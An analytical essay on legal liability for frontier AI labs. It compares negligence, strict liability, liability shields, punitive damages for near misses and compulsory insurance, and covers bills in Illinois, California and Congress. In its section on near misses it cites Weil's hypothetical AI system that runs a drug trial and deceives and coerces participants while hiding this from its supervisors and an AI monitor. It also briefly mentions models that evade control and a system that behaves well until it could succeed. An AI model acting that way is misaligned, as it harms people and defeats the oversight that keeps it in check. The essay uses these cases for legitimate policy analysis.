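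Shavell concluded that liability and regulation often work best together. Because regulators know less than companies, the precautions they require will be too weak for some companies and too strict for others. He therefore thought that obeying a regulation should not automatically excuse a company from liability, and that breaking one should not automatically make it liable. By this reasoning, a full safe harbour like Ball's is too generous, because a certified lab would have little reason to do more than its certificate required. Ball could answer that his competing bodies would fit their standards to different kinds of company, which a single regulator might not do.

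### Regulation under any liability rule

Ramakrishnan defends negligence at length but concludes that no liability rule is enough for frontier AI. One reason is that damages can't properly deter a harm that would bankrupt the lab. Another is that the prospect of lawsuits may discourage a lab from investigating its own risks, when almost everyone else relies on it to do so. Some of the worst risks, such as models that evade human control, are still poorly understood. Many of the outside experts who could study these risks used to work at the labs and may still own shares in them, and they need the labs' permission to test the models.

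He suggests ways legislatures could improve liability. A lab that harms someone could owe extra damages if it had not hired competent independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for the same omission. He doubts these changes would be enough, so he wants labs to have a legal duty to investigate and reduce their risks, and independent people to have the legal power to check that they do.

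Those people could work for private firms, so Ramakrishnan's proposal resembles Ball's more than one might expect. The two men have also written a paper together about regulating AI companies instead of individual models. Ball's reason is that labs change their models almost weekly, and that a threshold set for today's largest models will soon catch small companies too. They disagree over whether oversight should replace lawsuits. Ball's checks are voluntary and give a lab immunity, while Ramakrishnan would make checks compulsory and still let an injured person sue.

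Ball also distrusts a single public regulator. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and others whose work AI threatens would lobby it, perhaps for rules requiring a licensed professional to review a model's output. Agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and Congress may not fund them adequately. He cites the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which lacks money despite bipartisan support. But he acknowledges that the British and American AI safety institutes managed to hire able experts, which suggests that a regulator could too.

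Weil's main reply to advocates of regulation is that governments don't know enough to identify the right precautions in advance, while a lab that expects to pay for harm will use its own engineers to find them. Rules also give a lab little reason to do more than they require, whereas liability gives it a reason to prevent any harm it would have to pay for, including harm the regulator never thought of. His other reply is that liability, unlike regulation, needs no prior agreement on how dangerous AI is.

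The first point is persuasive for harms that a lab can pay for and that victims can trace to it. The second is less consistent with recent legislation. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that regulate frontier labs in advance, mostly by requiring them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators can support these requirements without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A strict liability law also needs votes from legislators who disagree about the danger, and so far it has not received enough of them.

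### Bills that would limit liability

The federal RISE Act (not New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers), introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis in June 2025, is the narrowest of the recent proposals. It would protect a developer from liability when an AI system makes a mistake while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish technical documents describing the system and its known weaknesses, and it would not be protected if it had been reckless. The misdiagnosed patient in Ramakrishnan's example could still sue her doctor, who is probably insured. The bill doesn't appear to have left committee and will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January.

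The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), introduced in February by Senator Bill Cunningham, proposed a much broader shield. It would have excused developers from liability for "critical harms" that they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, agree to follow the EU's safety requirements, or make a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a computing cost above $100m.

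The Illinois bill defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1bn in property damage, including harm from biological or nuclear weapons that a model had helped create, according to Fortune (2026). The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses almost the same thresholds, but would make labs strictly liable above them. Under the Illinois bill, a lab that carelessly caused 99 serious injuries could owe damages for all of them, but could owe nothing if it caused 100. The best defence of this odd result is that the threat of damages would add little when such a disaster might bankrupt the lab anyway, but $1bn would not bankrupt the largest labs.

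OpenAI backed the bill. The trade publication PPC Land describes this support as a change from mainly resisting restrictive bills. Anthropic opposed the bill, and one of its executives told reporters that transparency laws should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". On 22 May the state senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee, where it remained in July, according to BillTrack50.

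A week later the legislature passed a different bill, SB 315. It requires large developers to publish safety information, report serious incidents and undergo an independent audit every year (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The governor signed it on 6 July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

California's SB 813 was originally close to Ball's proposal. The law firm Pillsbury describes the 2025 version as a "certification shield", under which a developer certified by an approved private body would have had a defence against some civil claims. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 has no such defence. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must designate expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, but no lab has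 to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Failing to meet one of those standards does not by itself make a company liable.

Mondaq's law-firm commentary, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, describes the exact meaning of that phrase as unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in a company's favour. Courts could probably have done so in a negligence case anyway, since following a respected standard is already evidence of care. The new law therefore seems to add little protection. It is close to what Shavell recommended, because neither compliance nor non-compliance settles whether a company is liable.

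| | What a developer must do | What it gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Obtain certification from a licensed private body | Immunity for misuse by others | Not enacted |
| Federal RISE Act | Publish technical documents | Immunity for mistakes in professionals' work | Apparently still in committee |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report | Immunity for very large harms | In committee when last reported |
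| California SB 813, 2025 version | Obtain certification from an approved private body | A defence to some civil claims | Replaced by the signed version |
| California SB 813, as signed | Undergo an audit, if it chooses | Evidence to show a court | Law from January 2027 |

### Overriding state law

Because tort law is mostly state law, Congress could do more for labs than any state by overriding it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which Frazier supported. The moratorium covered state rules on civil liability for AI but exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, so ordinary negligence claims would probably have survived, while a special strict liability law like Rhode Island's would not. Weil wrote that the moratorium would leave "no accountability at all", which seems too strong. The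 Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the moratorium from the bill.

President Trump then tried a different approach, signing an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state's tort law, and six months later Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that Illinois and other states were regulating AI anyway. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers when somebody else uses their models unlawfully. If "penalising" included awards of damages, this would give labs much of the immunity Ball proposes without requiring certification. Congress doesn't appear to have enacted the recommendation.

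A national rule need not favour labs. Weil himself sees a case for federal liability rules, which Congress could combine with compulsory insurance and safety testing. Newsom called for strong national regulation when he signed SB 813, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But Congress might override state law first and then never agree on a replacement. Federal law doesn't give most people injured by an AI system a right to sue.

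### Granting a shield before serious harm

If it is too early to legislate because nobody knows how dangerous frontier models are, as opponents of new liability rules often say, it is also too early to grant labs immunity. A shield that saves labs $50m a year in expected damages leaves victims to bear those losses, just as a new liability for the same amount would move them to the labs. The shield's effect is easier to overlook because no public budget records it.

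A legislature considering a liability shield should therefore ask what labs will do in return. In the example of the $2m test, suppose a lab can get immunity by publishing a safety protocol, which costs it almost nothing. The lab skips the test, and expected harm stays at $5m. With the test, testing and harm together would have cost $3m, so the shield leaves society $2m worse off. If the lab must run the test to get immunity, that loss disappears. Industries with special protection usually give something in return. Congress limited the liability of nuclear power companies, for instance, but also required them to carry insurance and get federal licenses.

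A mistaken new liability may keep useful products off the market until legislators repeal it. But if a liability shield is a mistake, that may become clear only after a disaster. By then it may be too late to help the victims, because American courts are reluctant to apply new liabilities to past conduct. An expiry date would make legislators reconsider the shield, but it would not help anyone injured before then.

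Standards also need to exist before a shield takes effect. SB 813 originally gave California's agency until 2028 to publish its criteria for choosing auditors, and Newsom has since moved the deadline to May 2027. If the original shield had become law this autumn, it would have offered labs protection for passing checks that nobody was yet qualified to carry out.

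## Harms larger than a company can pay

Negligence and strict liability both rely on a company expecting to lose money if it causes harm, but a company can't lose more than it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. A small company can easily be judgment-proof. Character Technologies put its assets at no more than $100m when it filed for bankruptcy, and American juries have awarded more than that in single cases. The largest frontier labs could pay such an award many times over, but some of the disasters people fear from their models would cost more than any company is worth.

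*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little incentive to prevent it. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that causes $100,000 of harm as if it caused only $30,000, so he will take too little care and may take up activities he ought to avoid. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100m that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of losses. He also found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability.

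### A lab with $45m

In the earlier example, a worthwhile $2m test cuts the chance of a $100m accident from 5% to 1%. If the lab has only $45m and is liable for the accident, it loses all $45m and the victims bear the other $55m.

| Lab's expected cost | With the test | Without the test |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2.45m ($2m plus 1% of $45m) | $2.25m (5% of $45m) |
| Negligence | $2m | $2.25m |

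The lab runs the test under negligence but skips it under strict liability. Running the test removes the lab's whole expected liability of $2.25m under negligence, which is more than the test costs, but only $1.8m of it under strict liability, which is less. The figures are the same as in the case where victims claimed only 45% of their losses, because the reason the lab avoids paying the rest doesn't affect its decision.

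This advantage exists only when the lab has between $40m and $50m in assets. Under negligence, the lab runs the test if 5% of its assets is more than $2m, so it needs more than $40m. Under strict liability, the test saves it only 4% of its assets, so it needs more than $50m.

Negligence gives labs a reason to take precautions over a wider range of assets than strict liability does, and the gap is larger for precautions that remove only a little of the risk. Suppose a $0.8m test cuts the chance of a $100m accident from 5% to 4%. The test is worth running because it prevents $1m of expected harm. Under negligence, running it is in a lab's interest if the lab has more than $16m in assets, while under strict liability the lab needs more than $80m. But the test would have prevented only one accident in five, so a plaintiff would struggle to prove that skipping it caused her loss. Unless courts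 relax that requirement, the lab can skip the test without becoming liable, and negligence loses its advantage for such precautions.

### Mistakes by courts

The result also depends on how often careless labs escape liability. Under negligence, the lab with $45m saves only $0.25m by running the test. If courts excuse careless labs more than one time in nine, its expected liability without the test falls below $2m and it skips the test. Wrongly holding careful labs liable matters less here. If courts do so in 40% of cases, the lab's expected cost with the test rises to $2.18m, and it still runs the test. This difference is a point in favour of Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, which would make it harder for careless labs to escape liability but would sometimes hold careful ones liable.

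Shavell's model treats care as effort, which doesn't use up the money that victims could collect. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that if care costs money instead, strict liability can produce more care than a negligence rule. If a company expects an accident to take everything it has, any money it spent on precautions would have been lost in the accident anyway, so precautions are in effect cheaper for it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this effect matters less when accidents are unlikely. In the example, the effect lowers the cost of the test by about $20,000, too little to change the lab's decision.

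Negligence still does nothing about activity levels. A lab with $60m runs the $2m test under either rule. When it then decides whether to release the model, it counts $0.6m of the remaining $1m of expected harm under strict liability, but none of it under negligence. A lab too poor to pay in full may therefore be more careful under negligence and still release more models than it should.

### Catastrophes

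Ramakrishnan uses the judgment-proof problem to argue against strict liability for frontier labs. He imagines a lab worth less than $1tn that can release a model in one of two ways. The first has a 1% chance of causing $1tn of property damage. The second is more profitable but has a 1% chance of causing $5tn. Under strict liability, a disaster would bankrupt the lab either way, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer release gives the lab a better chance of convincing a jury that it was careful, and so of surviving. Ramakrishnan adds that a lab's senior lawyer could then tell its executives that following the best practices for testing may save the company, which she could not argue under strict liability.

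In another of his examples, a lab with $5bn could cause a $200bn catastrophe and can choose among three sets of precautions. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Lab's expected cost if liable | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4bn |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2.01bn |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1.05bn |
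| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $0.4bn |

Under strict liability, the lab takes the basic precautions, which cost it least overall. Under negligence, if courts accept the advanced precautions as reasonable, the lab takes those, because spending $50m and avoiding liability is better than the basic precautions' expected cost of $60m. Ramakrishnan's own numbers don't support his view that negligence would also give the lab a significant incentive to take the comprehensive precautions. If courts demanded those, complying would cost the lab $200m, so it would do better to take the basic ones and go bankrupt if the catastrophe happened.

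This lab would take less care if a court required all the care society needs than if the court required less. Negligence gives the lab a reason to take somewhat more care than strict liability does, but neither rule can make it spend more on care than it stands to lose.

### Damages for near misses

Weil agrees that ordinary damages can't deter disasters of this size, but he thinks courts could charge labs for the risk in smaller cases. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous new drug. When it can't recruit enough people honestly, it deceives and coerces them, and it hides this from both its human supervisors and another AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The company that used the system was lucky, because a system that would do this might have done something much worse. If a jury found that using it had carried a 0.2%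 chance of a $1tn catastrophe, the expected harm would be $2bn. Weil would divide that sum among the participants as punitive damages, giving each $20m in addition to $100,000 in compensation.

Suppose a lab lets its agents work overnight without supervision, which creates a 10% chance of a $1m incident and a one-in-a-million chance of a $1tn disaster. The expected harm is $100,000 from the incident and $1m from the disaster. But a lab worth $50bn could lose only $50bn in the disaster, so it counts that risk as $50,000. A $600,000 safeguard that removed both risks would prevent $1.1m of expected harm, but the lab would not buy it because it would save the lab only $150,000.

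Because the incident happens only one time in ten, a court would have to add $10m in punitive damages each time it did to make the lab count the full $1m. The lab would then expect to pay $0.1m in ordinary damages and $1m in punitive damages, and it would buy the safeguard.

Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's punitive damages are

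N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

where N is the expected harm from disasters too large to pay for, C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total expected harm from incidents small enough to pay for. The last fraction compares how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is linked to the disaster with how closely small injuries are linked to it on average. In the example N is $1m, C_P is $1m, C_T is $0.1m and the last fraction is 1, which gives $10m.

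Weil expects C_T to be easy to estimate, because a lab would probably withdraw a system after an incident and a court could then add up the harm the system had done. This seems mistaken. In the example, the system did $1m of harm, so punitive damages would be only $1m. Since the incident had only a 10% chance of happening, the lab would expect to pay $100,000, a tenth of the right amount. A court would need to know how likely both the incident and the disaster were beforehand.

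### Limits on punitive damages

American courts ordinarily award punitive damages only against a defendant who acted with malice or recklessness. A lab that was merely careless would not owe them, and neither would a careful lab held strictly liable. Weil told Filan that he doesn't expect courts to drop this requirement, though he thinks they should. A state legislature could drop it, but legislatures have mostly limited punitive damages instead. Florida, for instance, usually caps them at three times the plaintiff's loss or $500,000, whichever is greater.

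The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court overturned a decision by Utah's highest court that ordered an insurance company to pay $145m in punitive damages, on top of $1m in compensatory damages, for mishandling a claim. The Supreme Court said that few awards would satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process if the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages exceeded single digits. That ratio is ten to one in the example of the unsupervised agents, but it would be 100 to one if the disaster had a one-in-100,000 chance, and it is 200 to one in Weil's clinical trial. If courts allowed no more than nine to one, the company that ran the trial would pay $90m in punitive damages instead of $2bn.

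The Supreme Court has sometimes allowed much higher ratios. In 1993 it upheld $10m in punitive damages on an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's fraudulent scheme could have cost the victim millions. That is probably the best precedent for Weil, since the court considered harm that never happened. But the harm would have fallen on the plaintiff, and the defendant had acted in bad faith. In 2007, in a case brought by a smoker's widow against Philip Morris, the court held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, a group that would include almost everybody harmed in a $1tn disaster.

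Weil suggests that a statute might satisfy the court because it would give labs fair warning, but that solves only part of the problem. A legislature might do better to have the state collect the money as a fine, which has to pass a different constitutional test. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil already proposes paying part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety. This would also avoid giving someone $20m for a $100,000 injury.

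### Estimating a disaster that did not happen

Even without these limits, a jury would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened and that experts disagree about. Weil replies that regulation and every other policy for reducing AI risk also depend on some estimate of the risk. A jury can learn from how the system failed, while a regulator has to make its estimate before anything has gone wrong. Both sides would call experts, as they do in other technical cases. Weil also suggests testing the model itself. For each route to a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the model could follow it, and another the chance that it would if it could. Adding up the risks from each route gives a minimum for the total risk, since there may be routes that nobody thought to test.

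These replies are somewhat in tension. Weil says elsewhere that an incident should not lead experts to raise their estimates, since the lab did not know about it when it released the model. He reconciles the two by saying that a failure can reveal what the lab should have known. That is reasonable in principle, but jurors who have just heard how a system deceived a hundred people may find it hard to judge the lab only by what it could have known at release.

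He told Filan that juries don't need to be accurate so long as they are not systematically biased, because a lab responds to the average award it expects. But when estimates differ by factors of ten, the average award can be far too high even if juries are as likely to overestimate the risk as to underestimate it. Suppose the correct award for the risk from the unsupervised agents is $10m, but half of juries put the risk at ten times the true figure and half put it at a tenth. Half the awards are then $100m and half are $1m, so the average is $50.5m, about five times what it should be. Labs would give up practices that were worth the risk.

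One way to reduce the variation is to take the decision away from juries. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a fixed formula, in which damages rise with the number of items an incident matches on a list of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds it arbitrary, because it gives every item equal weight and many are matters of degree. He would accept a formula written into a statute if someone could find a good one, but he doesn't think anyone has.

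### Disasters without warnings

Weil concedes that charging a lab for near misses gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster if it is confident that no smaller incident would come first. A system capable of enormous damage might behave well until it could succeed. Someone might also use a model to make a biological weapon without first causing a smaller accident that anyone could sue over.

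Weil replies that the remedy can work without many incidents. Labs need only expect that a dangerous system would probably cause a smaller incident first, and if they respond by being careful, there may never be a lawsuit. He thinks some dangerous systems would reveal themselves early, either because they pursue a narrow goal that doesn't depend on avoiding detection afterwards, or because they attempt something ambitious and fail.

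The remedy works only if the incident is likely enough that the lab can pay the award. The rarer the incident, the larger the award must be to cover the same risk, and eventually it exceeds what the lab is worth. If the unsupervised agents had only a one-in-100,000 chance of causing the $1m incident, the court would need to award $100bn, twice what a lab worth $50bn could pay. For the same lab to cover the $2bn risk in Weil's clinical trial, the chance of an incident would have to be at least 4%. Below that, the judgment-proof problem that the remedy was meant to solve comes back.

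A lab might also prevent the small incidents without making the disaster any less likely. If the award were fixed at $10m, cutting the chance of an incident from 10% to 1% would save the lab $0.9m in expected punitive damages. Weil's formula is designed to remove this saving. When incidents become ten times rarer, C_T falls to a tenth of its previous value, so the award rises to $100m and the lab still expects to pay $1m. The lab gains from suppressing incidents only if it eliminates them entirely, because then there is no case in which to award damages, or if the awards become too large to collect.

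The last part of the formula adjusts punitive damages according to how much the precautions against a small harm would also reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose half of the expected small harm comes from agents that override other people's permissions and half from billing errors. Precautions that halve the first kind of harm would also halve the risk of disaster, while precautions against billing errors would not affect it. The formula then doubles the punitive damages for overriding permissions and allows none for billing errors, so the lab has a reason to work on the failures linked to disaster. But to apply the formula, a court would need to know which small failures share a cause with large ones, and that is one of the main open questions in AI safety.

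### Compulsory insurance

Legislators could instead make a lab prove in advance that someone can pay. Weil wants labs to carry liability insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A regulator would decide how much harm a model could do, and the lab could release it only if an insurer agreed to cover that amount or investors put up the money. One advantage is that even an executive who thinks catastrophe is a fantasy, and so ignores the prospect of damages, would have to take the premium into account.

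Companies that can't pay for all the harm they might do have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. If a lab with $45m bought $100m of cover, more than half of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. In Shavell's model, a company that cares only about its average costs buys no cover.

Suppose the law requires the lab to buy insurance for the full $100m, and insurers charge the expected loss. The premium is $5m without the test and $1m with it. The lab pays $3m in total if it runs the test and $5m if it doesn't, so it runs the test. A lab with unlimited assets would face the same costs under strict liability.

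This works only if the insurer can tell whether the lab ran the test. If it can't, it must charge the same premium either way, so the lab saves nothing by running the test. Insurance would then lead some labs to skip a test they would otherwise have run. A lab with $60m, for example, would have run it without insurance because it had enough of its own money at stake. Shavell concluded that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe it and usually weakens care when they can't. When they can't, it may be better to require companies to have a minimum amount of money, much as governments make oil drillers post bonds. He also warned that either requirement can keep out companies whose activities are worth more than the harm they risk, because they can't raise the money at the start.

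An insurer could probably check whether a lab had run a particular test, but would find it much harder to check how seriously the lab's staff took the results.

Insurers also have limits. Weil told Filan in 2024 that the largest policies covered about $10bn. Filan calculated that this would pay for about 1,000 deaths at the roughly $10m per life that American regulators use. Weil would initially treat any larger harm as uninsurable, and therefore as grounds for punitive damages, but would let a lab raise that threshold by showing that it had bought more cover.

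### The nuclear model

The United States has used compulsory insurance for a dangerous new technology before. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies would not build nuclear power plants while facing unlimited liability. The operator of a large reactor must buy private insurance, currently about $500m. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $160m for each of its reactors, for a total of roughly $16bn. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to compensate victims further. After a serious accident, operators also give up most of their defences, so their liability is in effect strict. Victims can sue a company that supplied a faulty part, but the operator's insurance covers that company too.

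Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar scheme for AI. It would apply to Critical AI Occurrences, events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The model's developer would be strictly liable, and nobody else would be liable. The law would cap what the developer owed and require it to carry insurance up to the cap. Making one company liable saves insurers from covering the same accident several times. The cap keeps premiums affordable, which Trout thinks is fair given how much good the models may do for others.

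Bankruptcy already limits what a lab can pay for the harm it causes. If a legal cap on liability is well above what the lab is worth, and the lab must insure up to the cap, it faces more liability than before. For example, a lab worth $50bn could spend $200m to remove a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1tn disaster. Without insurance, this would reduce the lab's expected losses by only $50m. With a $200bn cap and full insurance, it would lower the lab's premium by $200m, just enough to pay for the safeguard.

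Trout suggests that raising a cap much above $200bn would make labs do less without making them more careful. That depends on the safeguards available. If the safeguard in the example cost $300m, it would still be well worth installing because it prevents $1bn of expected harm, but the lab would install it only under a higher cap. Cover of $200bn would also be twenty times the largest policies that Weil described. Trout expects the government to step in for risks that private insurers can't cover at all. He prefers charging labs in advance for that protection to Weil's punitive damages, because a regular fee is more predictable than a lawsuit.

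American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that sells liability cover to nuclear plants, sends engineers to inspect the plants and shares their recommendations with the operators. A separate mutual insurer, owned by the operators, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects itself. The institute once helped to force out a company's chief executive by showing its unheeded warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator. The shared layer of the Price-Anderson scheme may have encouraged this kind of discipline, since each operator could have to pay for an accident at another operator's plant.

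Weil thinks nuclear power is the wrong model for AI liability. Engineers know how to make a reactor safe, and regulators can require them to do so, which makes it less important who bears the remaining risk. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so he wants labs and their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes, to give them a reason to learn how to make these systems safe. He thinks a cap on liability makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims.

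The nuclear record is also a limited test. The best-known American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71m, and no accident has reached the shared layer of coverage. Because the industry has a strong federal regulator, it is hard to say how much of its safety is due to the insurers.

### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance normally makes people less careful, since somebody else pays for their accidents. Its effect on labs depends on whether insurers do enough to offset this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes insurers that have inspected their customers, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. It also describes insurers that have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

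He finds that insurers can contribute most where companies would otherwise take far too little care, which is more often true of catastrophes that hit strangers than of ordinary accidents involving customers. A company whose product hurts its customers loses sales, so it already has a reason to prevent such accidents. Frontier labs also have particular reasons to neglect catastrophes. They are racing for customers, their rivals can copy much of their safety research, and the labs that move fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the danger.

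But Trout doesn't expect the market to solve this on its own, and he thinks a badly designed mandate could be nearly useless. If the law required every AI company to buy a little cover for every kind of harm, insurers would compete on price and have little reason to inspect anyone closely. He would instead require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes only, ideally through a single mutual insurer that they owned together. No rival could then undercut the insurer or benefit from its research. Labs could not satisfy the requirement with a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, because that would amount to insuring themselves.

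A mutual insurer would give each lab a financial interest in the others' safety, and the insurer's engineers might understand the models better than a government inspector. But it would also let a handful of competitors decide how much safety to demand of each other. Nuclear operators mostly serve different regions, so they lose little by being strict with each other or sharing what they know. Frontier labs compete for the same customers, so they might be reluctant to open their systems to a rival's inspectors. They might also agree on standards that all of them could easily meet.

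### What insurers refuse to cover

Ordinary insurers have been moving away from covering AI. In 2025 the American insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked state regulators to let them exclude claims related to AI from policies they sell to businesses, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. Since January 2026 insurers have also been able to add standard clauses excluding harm from generative AI to general liability policies. Insurers are worried partly because many customers use the same few models. An insurer can pay for one very large accident, but a fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

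These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, not the labs. A small deployer that loses its cover is more likely to be judgment-proof, so people it harms have more reason to sue the lab that made the model. Deployers may also ask labs to agree to reimburse their losses, or may avoid riskier uses of AI.

The exclusions support Trout's view that insurance for AI catastrophes won't appear without government action. But insurers often avoid a new risk until they have enough claims to price it, and a few specialists already sell cover for AI failures, so the exclusions don't show that the risks are too great to insure. Insurers can't wait for claims from catastrophes, though, so they would have to set prices using models of how a disaster might happen. Juries would face the same estimation problem under Weil's remedy.

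A legislature that requires insurance has to consider what happens if nobody will sell it. Under Weil's version of the requirement, a lab that can find neither an insurer nor enough capital of its own can't release the model. If the required amount were $1tn, that would probably stop every lab, and the requirement would work as a ban.

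## Whether the threat of lawsuits makes labs look for risks or avoid knowing them

Insurers, juries and regulators can judge the risk of a frontier model only if somebody has studied it, and most of that study happens inside the labs. Axios describes liability as a direct financial incentive for labs to identify risks and test for them before release. Ramakrishnan thinks liability can also discourage testing, because a lab that tests for a danger and records the result creates evidence against itself.

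### A record that helps the other side

Suppose a lab's engineers suspect that a new model could help people break into hospital computers. They test the model, it succeeds in 3 of 100 attempts, and they write a memo. The lab adds a safeguard and releases the model. A year later a criminal breaks into a hospital's computers with the help of an AI system, and the hospital sues.

The memo shows that the model was capable of such an attack, which helps the hospital prove causation. It also shows that the lab knew of the danger, and a company that consciously disregards a danger may owe punitive damages. The lab can argue that the memo proves it was careful, but a jury might not agree, so the lab's lawyers might wish that nobody had written it.

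Bad test results can frighten customers and attract criticism as well as lead to lawsuits, so labs have several reasons to avoid looking for risks. Makers of chemicals and cars face the same temptation, but federal agencies can require them to test their products and report hazards. Ramakrishnan argues that a self-interested lab has less reason to test because no comparable system covers AI. He doesn't think labs act only from self-interest, but he sees no reason to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

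The public also depends more on AI labs than on most companies for information about their products' risks. A university chemist can buy a solvent and test it without asking the manufacturer, but outsiders can study an unreleased model only if the lab lets them.

*Catastrophic Liability* is more optimistic, arguing that good records reduce a careful developer's liability. It cites research on nuclear power by Decker and Rauhut, who heard from judges, lawyers and insurers that thorough records of how a company manages its risks can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. It also cites a study of Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance hid "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. These findings are compatible because records help a company that acted on what it learned but hurt one that learned of a danger and went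 ahead, even if it had good reasons.

### What a lab gains by looking

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden flaw that would cause $10m of expected harm to strangers. A $1m investigation would find the flaw if it exists, and a $2m fix would remove it. On average the lab would spend $1.4m ($1m plus 20% of $2m) to prevent $2m of harm (20% of $10m), so the investigation is worthwhile.

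Under strict liability, the lab pays for the harm whether or not it knew about the flaw. Staying ignorant costs it $2m and investigating costs $1.4m, so it investigates.

Under negligence, whether the threat of lawsuits makes a lab look for risks depends on whether a court would expect a reasonable lab to have looked. Ignorance is not always an excuse. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. But if a flaw is of a new kind that hardly anyone tests for, a lab that never looked may not be liable. If the lab looks and finds the flaw, it must pay to fix it or risk having its own memo used against it in court. The lab will investigate only if it thinks there is more than a 70% chance that a court would call its ignorance careless.

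Strict liability loses this advantage if looking for risks also makes harm easier to trace. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a lab deciding whether to publish a model's weights or host the model on its own computers, where it can log what users do. In the example, misuse would cause $6m of expected harm if the model were hosted and $10m if it were published. Victims could use the logs to trace 80% of the harm from the hosted model, but they could trace only 20% of the harm from the published one.

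| | Host the model | Publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $6m | $10m |
| Lab pays under strict liability | $4.8m | $2m |
| Lab pays under negligence, if a court finds hosting careful and publishing careless | $0 | $2m |

A strictly liable lab would save $2.8m by publishing the model, even though publishing adds $4m of harm. Under negligence, the lab does better by hosting the model, provided the court makes those two findings. A lab that hosts its model can be similarly tempted to keep fewer logs or delete them early.

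Ramakrishnan concludes that switching rules would not solve the problem, because each rule discourages investigation more than the other in one respect. Evidence of fault still matters under strict liability, because juries can award punitive damages and tend to award more for pain and suffering when a company behaved badly. A legislature could abolish both kinds of award, but compensation for financial losses alone often gives companies too little reason to be careful.

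He also warns that a lab may take bigger risks once it knows it has caused enormous harm and expects the damages to bankrupt it. The trial may be years away, and before then a very profitable new model might save the company, while another disaster would cost it little more.

### What negligence suits bring to light

An older argument for negligence liability is that it exposes what companies knew. Jacob and Shapira argue in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022) that people who sue for negligence have to ask what the company knew, when it knew it, whether it could have prevented the harm and how it compares with its competitors. Most of these questions don't arise under strict liability. Customers, employees and regulators therefore learn much more from a negligence case about how the company is likely to behave, and the company can lose business even if an insurer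 pays the damages.

This could explain why some doctors' organisations lobbied for strict liability in the 1990s, although it would have made doctors easier to sue successfully. Insurance covers a doctor's damages but not the loss of her reputation. Jacob and Shapira also cite a study which found that American obstetricians treated fewer private patients and more patients on government insurance after being found negligent. In Israel, defendants in malpractice cases paid more in settlements than courts awarded in comparable cases, perhaps to keep the details private.

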